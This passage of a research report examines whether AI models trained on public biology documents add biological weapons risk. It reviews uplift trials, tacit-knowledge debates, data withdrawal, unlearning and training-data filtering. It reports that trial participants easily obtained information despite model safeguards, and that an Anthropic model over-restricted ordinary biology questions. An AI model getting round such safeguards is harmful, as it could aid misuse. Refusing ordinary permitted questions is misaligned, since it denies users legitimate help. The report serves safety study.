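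Training on databases converted into text can also teach a model skills that it learns poorly from papers. When Seo and colleagues added converted databases to training data made up of papers and general text, the score for locating features in DNA and RNA rose from 0.226 to 0.468, and the score for designing proteins that bind to a target rose from 0.297 to 0.645. Adding the databases barely improved the score on questions that required linking facts about genes, proteins and drugs, which papers often state directly.

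### Recitation and correct answers as evidence

A model may have learned from a report even if it can't recite it. Apertus, for example, was trained in a way that discouraged recitation, but it still learned language. Whether a model recites a passage also depends on how it is tested. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a model's ability to continue a passage varies with where the opening words appear in the text it receives.

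The form of the question can also greatly affect whether a test detects what a model has learned. When Wei and colleagues supplied the rest of an invented biography, their larger model could identify a missing detail almost every time after 16 copies, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. In another test, the team planted conversations by users with invented personalities. Given a username, the models chose the right personality from ten options about as often as they would by chance, which on its own would suggest that they had learned no connection. But given the personality, the best model chose the right username 34% of the time for conversations planted 64 times.

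A correct answer may come from a different document, such as the columns in the tulip example, or from no single document. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. *KoAGE* notes that a model can sometimes work out what a new word means from its parts. A chatbot might likewise infer a report's conclusion from general biology.

Even when a model quotes a document exactly, it may have learned the wording from other text. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 passages that a small model could recite, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained another model. The new model could still complete a significant share of the passages word for word. One likely reason is that near-copies remained, since an exact search misses a sentence if a quotation mark has changed or a line break has moved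 (*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, 2026). Shared phrases may also contribute. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) links memorisation in later training to how often fragments of a passage occur elsewhere in the data.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using invented facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses made-up documents, and its models could almost never complete a document they had not trained on. For a real report, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the report, then compare their answers. Training a large model twice to test one document would be very expensive, but *Train Once, Answer All* shows that researchers can run many such experiments in a single training run.

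## How much danger does absorption add to data that is already public?

A model that has learned the contents of a public report adds danger if it lets someone do things they couldn't do with a search engine and a library. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call this added danger the marginal risk in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review of the early evidence. Researchers who run experiments with people usually call it "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in what people can do caused by access to AI, but avoids using the word as its main term because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

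How much a model adds depends on the other obstacles. Suppose a gardener wants to make Harbour Lantern bulbs flower early, and has a 50% chance of finding the method, an 80% chance of getting the bulbs and a 10% chance of keeping them healthy all winter. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%. Even a model that always supplied the method would only double this to 8%. If a search engine already gave the gardener a 90% chance of finding the method, the model would raise the overall chance only from 7.2% to 8%. For an expert with a 50% chance of finding the method but a 90% chance of keeping the bulbs healthy, the model would raise the overall chance much more, from 36% to 72%.

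A single model could help someone find obscure material, translate or explain it, combine scattered items, and answer questions when something goes wrong.

### Finding and explaining obscure material

One of the first studies, a 2023 classroom exercise, ended with a warning that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But Peppin and colleagues point out that it had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much risk the chatbots added.

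Later studies added a comparison group that had only the internet. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. According to Peppin and colleagues, the exercise involved 45 people with varying expertise, working in groups that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The groups with a model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant effect. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and such small studies could have missed a moderate effect.

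It is still disputed whether models reveal anything that a search would not. An American government commission on biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that they offered no information beyond what was on the internet. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced dangerous information that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the remark as a warning sign. Amodei was commenting on a competitor in an interview, so his remark is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Both statements could be true, since a fact can be online and still be very hard to find.

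A model will seldom memorize a single obscure report, and if a chatbot can find the report through web search, a person often can too. A model helps more when the user doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the result.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help on computer-based tasks. Ten biology novices without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 biology novices with science and programming backgrounds took on longer problems. With access to several leading models from 2025, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (uncertainty range: 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

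*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter critique of the study, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the improvement is smaller than the multiple makes it sound, and novices with models were still usually wrong. With models, they outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that a more skilled user could have gotten more out of them.

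One of the longer tasks came close to isolating the effect of a model's explanations. The researchers gave both groups the published paper behind the problem, so nobody had to find it. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the advantage of having a model. None of these studies measured translation separately, although it is the most obvious way a model could make a foreign-language archive useful to someone who can't read it.

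### The compilation effect

The compilation effect arises when several harmless documents together answer a question that none of them answers alone. Suppose the garden never wrote its tulip report. A letter mentions that the Harbour Lantern bulbs spent the winter in the chapel cellar, a ledger records the cellar's temperature, and a diary records when the flowers opened. An archivist could release any one of them without giving away the method, but a reader with all three can work it out.

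Some public documents are more dangerous together than separately, but until recently someone had to know that they were related and have the expertise to connect them. A model could reduce that work in two ways. It might have learned the separate facts in training and combine them in an answer, or a user might collect the documents and ask the model what they imply. Keeping the documents out of a training corpus would prevent only the first.

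The trial most relevant to this effect comes from Amazon (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The researchers describe the concern as a model helping a non-expert turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". They recruited 527 people with some scientific education but no expertise, and asked them to write plans in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some worked with only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

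The team counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Biology did not meet this standard and showed the least uplift of the four areas. The radiological plans did meet it, which shows that the trial could detect an effect and makes the biology result more convincing. After Amazon changed the model and its filters, the radiological result fell below the threshold in a second test. But the standard is strict, so the model could have given biology participants smaller or less consistent help. Experts also rated the model's teaching as equal to a specialist's in 19% of the biology cases, compared with 69% in chemistry.

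Anthropic's planning trials produced a different result. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people who had up to two days and a version of Claude without safeguards scored much higher than an internet-only group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical errors. The two companies used different models, scenarios and grading rules, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a finding about one model may not apply to another.

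Neither company isolated the compilation effect. Plans can improve because a model supplies a missing fact, corrects a misunderstanding or organises the writing better. Researchers could test the effect directly with an invented archive like the garden's, with the clues to a harmless secret spread over hundreds of documents. They could then count how many people worked out the secret with a model and how many with only a search engine.

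### Help in the laboratory

Even with a plan, getting an experiment to work is hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

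Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them. This surprised most of the 77 forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

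| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that, even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have made success less likely. People with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a higher share of the model group than of the internet-only group reached the step. In the most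 basic core task, keeping cells alive, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over time, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

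*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gives a different explanation for some of the failures. For this reanalysis, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people with access to models requested the right materials and that only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

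The models had often given bad advice at this stage, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, although the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect.

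Such trials take much longer than the gap between model releases. One of the organisers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says that four leading models came out while the trial was running, and that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside them. Participants got their laboratory and materials for free, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But they had only four hours a day for eight weeks, and many were still learning how to use the models.

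### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If biology depends heavily on it, a model trained on text can add only limited danger, whichever documents it has absorbed.

Peppin and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They argue that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs, and that the later barriers, including equipment, materials and specialist training, are formidable. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The failure of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which CSIS recounts spent millions of dollars on biological weapons in the 1990s, supports their argument. But CSIS emphasises how far the cult got with fewer than two dozen technical members, when the American programme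 had employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view, arguing that much of what experts call tacit knowledge can be put into words. They cite past cases in which people succeeded at difficult technical projects. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user develop a biological weapon. But accurate guidance does not ensure that a novice will succeed, and the laboratory trial suggests a large gap between the two. Peppin and colleagues' case is also limited, because they relied on small studies of older models, and a statistically insignificant result does not show that the effect is zero.

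The disagreement is partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish routine laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that basic hand techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

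The trial partly supports this. More than half the novices in each group learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be harder. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with only eight people, everyone also did surprisingly well at simple procedures, and access to Claude made no visible difference. Yet only nine of the 153 people in the larger trial completed all three core tasks. Many people can evidently learn individual skills quickly, with or without a model, but completing a whole sequence is much harder. Models could help most with the whole sequence, because it includes decisions that someone can describe in text.

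Obtaining materials is a separate barrier, though Anthropic argues that it is shrinking as equipment and synthetic DNA get cheaper. The trials provide no evidence on this, since the organisers supplied the materials. Someone with a model's advice would still need materials, so screening DNA orders would still be useful even if every relevant document were in a training corpus.

Most of the trials also study novices, although a trained biologist may be a greater concern. Supplying a missing piece of information helps someone more if they can already do the rest. METR's author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

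### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty with caution. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 it gave this rating to a version of GPT-5, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In 2026 it gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models.

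Anthropic has gone further. It judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. It concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but held this view "with some uncertainty". Both companies have since released newer models.

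These ratings combine test results with judgement about how cautious to be, so they are not measurements of risk. Outsiders can check them only in part. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and noted that it depends on labour-intensive evaluations involving people. Automated tests are faster, but many have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions are no longer informative about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, so the 2025 trial may be going out of date on the tasks that matter most.

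Reports of actual misuse are also hard to interpret. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers sought help with experiments on dangerous viruses. Anthropic said that it did not consider the cases evidence of imminent threats and that it is difficult to tell what such users intend.

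To connect laboratory results to the risk of an outbreak, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. If a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. These are opinions, but they suggest that the forecasters expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect of better laboratory skills.

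The same knowledge also helps people prevent and treat disease. CSIS, which wants stricter safeguards, expects AI to speed up vaccine discovery and improve diagnosis. Public health laboratories already have the skills and materials that a novice lacks, so they may gain more from a good answer. Restricting answers therefore also takes useful help away from legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been switching to a weaker model when people asked ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a change to the safeguards in August cut these biology-related switches by about 85%.

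### The contribution of a single dataset

The recent trials all measured how much a whole model helped, so they can't show how much of that help, if any, came from a particular declassified report or virus dataset.

The comparison groups also had internet access, so they could have used the same public documents. If a report helped both groups equally, the trial would find no difference between them, even though publishing the report had made everyone more capable. A finding of no uplift is therefore not evidence that a release was safe. A large uplift also doesn't show that a particular release caused it, because the model could have learned the relevant skills from thousands of ordinary papers.

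To measure the effect of one dataset, researchers would have to compare novices using two models that differed only in whether they had trained on it. Suppose 5% of novices succeeded with one model and 6% with the other. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 people in total and cost $1.9 million.

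Comparing the two models' answers directly would take far fewer resources, but it would not show whether a person could use what the model had learned.

Without such a test, the best guide to the added danger is how much of the dataset's information is available elsewhere. Absorbing a report that repeats textbook explanations probably adds very little danger. Absorbing measurements that nobody else has published could add more, but probably only if a developer has turned the tables into prose.

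## Can released data be withdrawn once models have been trained on it?

Suppose a garden posts a report on its tulips and later deletes the page. By then a web archive may have saved the report, Common Crawl may have copied it, several corpora may contain the text, and a few models may have been trained on it. The garden controls only its own website. To get the other copies removed, it has to find out who holds them and ask for their deletion, and most of the holders can refuse.

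### The original site

A publisher can take down its own page at any time and confirm the removal by trying to open it. Removing the page sooner lowers the chance that a crawl has already copied it. If each monthly crawl has a 20% chance of copying the page (the invented figure used earlier), the chance that the archive contains a copy reaches 79% after seven months, roughly as long as the Iraqi document portal was open.

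Taking down a government record does not make it secret again. In the United States, that requires reclassification, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets strict conditions for reclassifying information that was properly released. The head of the agency must approve the reclassification of each document in writing, as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The information must also be able to be "reasonably recovered without bringing undue attention to the information". An agency might meet that condition for paper reports that only a few historians had borrowed, but hardly for a file that had been on a public website for a year. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most university research.

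### Mirrors and web archives

Developers of datasets that show identifiable people have had to decide what they can promise participants who withdraw. *HABIT* (2026), a collection of videos for training robots, promises to remove a participant within fourteen business days from every mirror its developers control, and to leave that person out of all later versions. But it warns participants that copies others have already downloaded "cannot be recalled".

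*BabelFake* (2026), a collection of faked videos for testing detection software, will go only to approved researchers. Its developers will keep a list of recipients, notify them of each withdrawal and require them to delete the data. A recipient could ignore the notice, but the developers would know whom to contact. Pannu told Axios that high-risk pathogen data should not be posted where no one can track who downloads it.

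Web archives are easier to identify than anonymous downloaders, but they exist to keep pages that publishers remove. Some publishers therefore try to stop archives from copying their pages. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit access by the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt. Several large publishers had already blocked it because they feared AI companies would take training data from its collection. If government agencies did the same, the public would lose an independent record of what officials had published and later removed.

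### Crawl snapshots

Common Crawl accepts removal requests, but it does not delete pages from its existing archive files. Skrenta (2025), who runs Common Crawl, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that editing these files would break their integrity. Skrenta says the organization instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

Publishers have had trouble finding out whether Common Crawl has deleted their pages. In December 2024 its lawyer told a Danish publishers' group that the foundation had removed about half of the members' content. A year later The Atlantic found that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The public search tool also reported "no captures" of the New York Times in any crawl from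 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Skrenta denies misleading publishers and says the tool was never meant to confirm removals. Either way, an empty search result is not evidence of deletion. A publisher could get better evidence by recording where the archive stores its page before requesting removal, then checking that file afterwards.

Whether Common Crawl has to delete anything is still disputed. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that an American publishers' group sent it a legal letter in June 2026, demanding that it stop copying members' articles and remove those it already had. The letter relies on copyright, but reports written by US federal employees generally have no copyright in the United States. An agency therefore could not make the same argument about its own files and would probably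 have to rely on Common Crawl's goodwill.

A removal request can also draw attention to the document. Common Crawl (2025) publishes every legal opt-out request it receives, so that people who use its data know what owners want left out. This is useful to a newspaper, but if an agency named a single dangerous report, anyone reading the registry could see which report the agency was worried about. A request covering a large section of a website would reveal less, but it would also keep harmless pages out of later crawls. The agency could also talk to Common Crawl privately before sending a formal request.

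### Derived corpora

Deleting a page from Common Crawl would not delete it from the corpora that developers have already built. PPC Land reports more than fifty of these, with tens of millions of downloads. Some were made from other corpora. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) filtered FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, and released the result as a new, smaller corpus in 20 languages. A document later removed from FineWeb-2 could remain in the smaller corpus. The filter favours structured, informative text, so it might be more likely to have kept a clear technical report than most other pages.

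Maintainers can withdraw a corpus if they learn of a serious enough problem. The developers of LAION-5B, a list of links to five billion captioned images, took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that they released a cleaned version the following August. Removing an image from its original website also cut off access through LAION-5B's link. Text corpora usually contain the text itself, so a page's text stays readable in old copies of the corpus after the original page disappears.

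*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* advises maintainers to set up a removal process from the start and encourage users to switch to the updated version. It also warns that hosting a corpus on several platforms makes it harder to keep every copy up to date. But nobody can check that users have deleted the old version.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* criticises opt-out schemes that expect people to find their own information in a huge dataset. An agency with a private list of its documents is in a better position, because a dataset's maintainer with a search index could search for every document on it. The search would probably miss synthetic rewrites, which may repeat a finding in different words and without the original web address.

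### Signals that ask crawlers to stay away

A website's operator can use a public file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to copy its pages. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should avoid. In most places this is only a request, but in the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect a copyright holder's machine-readable objection to text and data mining.

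In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that only 0.7% to 3.8% opted out of AI training, depending on the country. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, only 18–53% blocked Common Crawl's. The others could block one AI company's crawler and still be copied into Common Crawl's archive, which many companies use. These figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl and so left out many that block it.

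Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on one of their university's websites every two weeks. One version let most crawlers into only one folder, and another banned them from the whole site. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules.

| Crawler | One folder allowed | Whole site banned |
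|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0% | 3% |

The two crawlers that fully obeyed the full ban belong to companies that promise to respect robots.txt, while Perplexity and ByteDance made no such promise. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found a similar pattern in a six-month test. Seven AI crawlers visited, and all obeyed except Bytespider, the only one whose company had not promised to. GPTBot's result for the partial ban suggests that agencies may not be able to rely on robots.txt to protect one folder while leaving the rest of a site open, although that result comes from a single website. Neither study could fully account for crawlers that hide their identity.

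Robots.txt is less effective against retrieval. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, found that about 15% of the AI tools that fetch pages to answer a user's question opened pages disallowed by robots.txt on European sites in the first half of 2026. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply when a user prompts the visit. TollBit has an interest in making the problem look large because it sells publishers a remedy, but OpenAI's policy supports the general point.

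A website can also block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Since September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers from new customers' pages that carry advertising. Most government pages have no advertising, so an agency would have to turn blocking on.

All these measures affect only future visits, unless a developer chooses to apply new objections to old copies. The *Apertus* team did this by checking websites' current robots.txt files and removing matching pages from years of earlier crawls. *Apertus* estimates that this removed about 8% of its English data. If a site had no robots.txt file, the team treated its pages as usable. An agency that shut down a whole website might have given its old pages less protection than one that left the site up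 and banned crawlers in robots.txt. But because anyone can read robots.txt, the ban should cover a broad section of the site and not name the sensitive file.

### Retraining a model

The surest way to remove a document's influence from a model is to delete every copy from the corpus and train a new model from scratch. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of a large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. No developer is likely to spend that on one document, but developers train new models regularly and could leave the document out of the next one at little extra cost. Users would still have access to the old model's knowledge until the developer withdrew that model.

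Even retraining a model without certain data can cause it to reveal other data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers removed the email addresses that a model could reproduce and repeated the last stage of its training. The new model produced other addresses that the first had not revealed. The researchers had to repeat the process four times before the same prompts produced no more. The experiment involved short personal details, so it's weak evidence about technical reports, but it suggests that developers should test the whole model again after a removal.

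According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), an opinion from the EU's data protection board allows European privacy regulators to order a company that used personal data unlawfully to erase the dataset, or even the model, if the order is proportionate. This could help a patient whose genome was in the data, but not an agency that regretted publishing measurements of a virus.

### Machine unlearning

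Machine unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set), then trains the model further so that it does badly on the forget set but still does well on the retain set. Some methods make unwanted answers less probable, while others disrupt the model's internal representation of the subject.

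The developer first has to decide what the model should forget. In the tulip example, that could be the report's wording, the figure of eleven days, or the whole technique of making bulbs flower early. If the model learned the figure from gardening columns, it may still know it after the wording is removed. Removing the whole technique would also remove what the model learned from harmless books.

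Unlearning often works on standard tests, but as of 2026 the results do not hold up reliably. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that many methods mainly suppress answers and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. A small amount of further training can bring back the suppressed answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls such weaknesses fundamental limitations of current methods.

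Unlearning can also damage safe knowledge closely related to the material being removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that severe damage of this kind can go unnoticed while scores on a broad test stay high. For example, a model that had unlearned a dangerous virology result might also give worse answers about vaccines.

Testing only the model may not be enough. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, concludes that existing tests do not show whether removal lasts through later updates or extends to information stored outside the model. A chatbot that has unlearned a report could still find a copy through web search. For now, unlearning is better as an extra obstacle to retrieving data from a model that a company controls than as proof of deletion.

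### Downloaded open-weight models

If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the model for every user at once or filter its answers. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that such filters are ineffective for open-weight models, because users run those themselves. The developer can delete the official download and release a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working, even offline, and the developer cannot confirm that people have deleted them.

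A corrected version of a model is also less secure the more copies of the data remain. Users can train an open-weight model further, so someone who still had the data could use it to restore what the developer had removed. Axios makes the same point about biological models whose developers left out virus data from the start. Withdrawing a dataset before many people have copied it therefore protects both current and future open-weight models.

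### What was already true of print

Nobody could reliably withdraw a printed report either. The government could not retrieve the weapons reports it had sold before 2002, and a library copy can last for decades. But somebody had to order each report, and the seller might have kept the buyer's address. A web crawler, by contrast, copies pages without anyone requesting them, and developers then pass the copies on to people who may never know they have them.

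A trained model can give someone a report's findings even if they have never heard of the report, and it does not store the report as a separate file that could be found and deleted. However, a model probably retains little of a document that appears only a few times in its training corpus. For an obscure report, the readable copies left in archives and corpora are likely to matter more than the models trained on it.

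Crawlers' copies are often incomplete, which is one reason to take a file down even after crawlers have found it. A developer who wants the rest of a truncated PDF has to download it from the web again.

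## Can developers keep sensitive biology out by filtering their training data?

Developers can search a corpus for documents on a dangerous subject and remove them before training begins. This kind of data filtering differs from ordinary quality checks, which do not depend on a document's subject, and from unlearning, which happens after the model has learned the material.

A filter that covers a whole subject can work without identifying particular reports. If it removes the reviews, summaries and synthetic rewrites of a report along with the original, the model loses most of its chances to learn the findings. But a broad filter also removes useful science, since most writing about dangerous viruses comes from people trying to prevent or treat disease.

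### How a two-stage filter works

A capable language model could classify each document well, but running one on billions of documents would cost too much. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a keyword search first, then a more careful check on only the documents that matched.

The keywords were the technical terms that a language model had extracted from the papers behind WMDP-Bio. The team left out terms that were too common in 66,360 general biology papers. The filter kept any document that contained fewer than two of the keywords, and more than nine-tenths of the corpus met that condition.

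The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that scored each document from 0 to 1, and the filter removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. Suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for making tulips flower early, and the keyword list includes "bulb" and "chilling". A recipe that involves chilling a fennel bulb would match both words, but the classifier should give it a low score, so the filter would keep it.

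The classifier learned from about 198,000 labelled examples. The information in scientific papers can also appear in a lecture, an exam or a news article, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added labelled web pages. Running both stages on the whole corpus added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

### False alarms and misses

A filter can mistakenly remove a harmless document (a false alarm) or keep a dangerous one (a miss). Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

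Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones. The keyword list matches 98% of the dangerous documents and 8% of the harmless ones, and a classifier then checks the matches. A cautious classifier removes 95% of the dangerous documents it checks and 5% of the harmless ones, while a lenient classifier removes 60% and 0.5%. The table shows the results for these invented figures.

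| Filter | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 20 | 79,920 |
| Keywords and cautious classifier | 69 | 3,996 |
| Keywords and lenient classifier | 412 | 400 |

Even with the cautious classifier, about four out of five removed documents are harmless, because dangerous documents are so rare to begin with.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a labelled set of documents, about 36% of which were on the target subject. The list matched 98% of those documents, but only 44% of all its matches were on the subject. Documents on the subject make up a much smaller share of a real corpus, so false positives would probably make up a larger share of the matches there.

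The team preferred false alarms to misses, so it set the threshold in the main version of the two-stage filter at about 0.01. As a result, the filter removed many documents that the classifier rated as very probably harmless.

If a filter misses a few scattered documents, the damage may be small, since a model usually retains little from a document it sees once. Misses that have something in common, such as a language the filter wasn't trained on, are more serious, because the model could learn the subject from those documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across languages as an open question.

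### What filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test the effects of filtering. The models were identical except for their training data. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science. When the team used the classifier in this last stage, they replaced the removed documents with biology documents that had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science similar.

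The team tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio. The first was the multiple-choice test without the questions that models could answer from the options alone. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together, which made it harder to succeed by comparing them. Guessing would score about 25% on either version. The last column averages scores on four general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

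| Filter in pretraining | Filter in last stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters reduced the models' accuracy to nearly the level of guessing when a program scored each answer separately. The models still did better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests.

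The filters did little damage to general ability. A filtered model had the best general score, but almost all of its improvement came from one reading test, so this doesn't show that filtering improves models. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, the keywords-only model scored 43.2% and the unfiltered model scored 44.9%. Using the classifier in the last stage brought the score back to 44.8%. A more careful filter can therefore preserve useful knowledge without restoring much unwanted knowledge.

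The models were weak by 2025 standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning facts about a subject, but it leaves open whether a much larger model could work out those facts from general biology.

### Later retraining and retrieval

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the team also tested whether doing so could teach the filtered models the removed subject. The models substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text on that subject, over as many as 10,000 training steps. They were more than ten times as resistant as models that relied on safeguards added after training. The team acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and it is about 0.05% of the amount each model was originally trained on.

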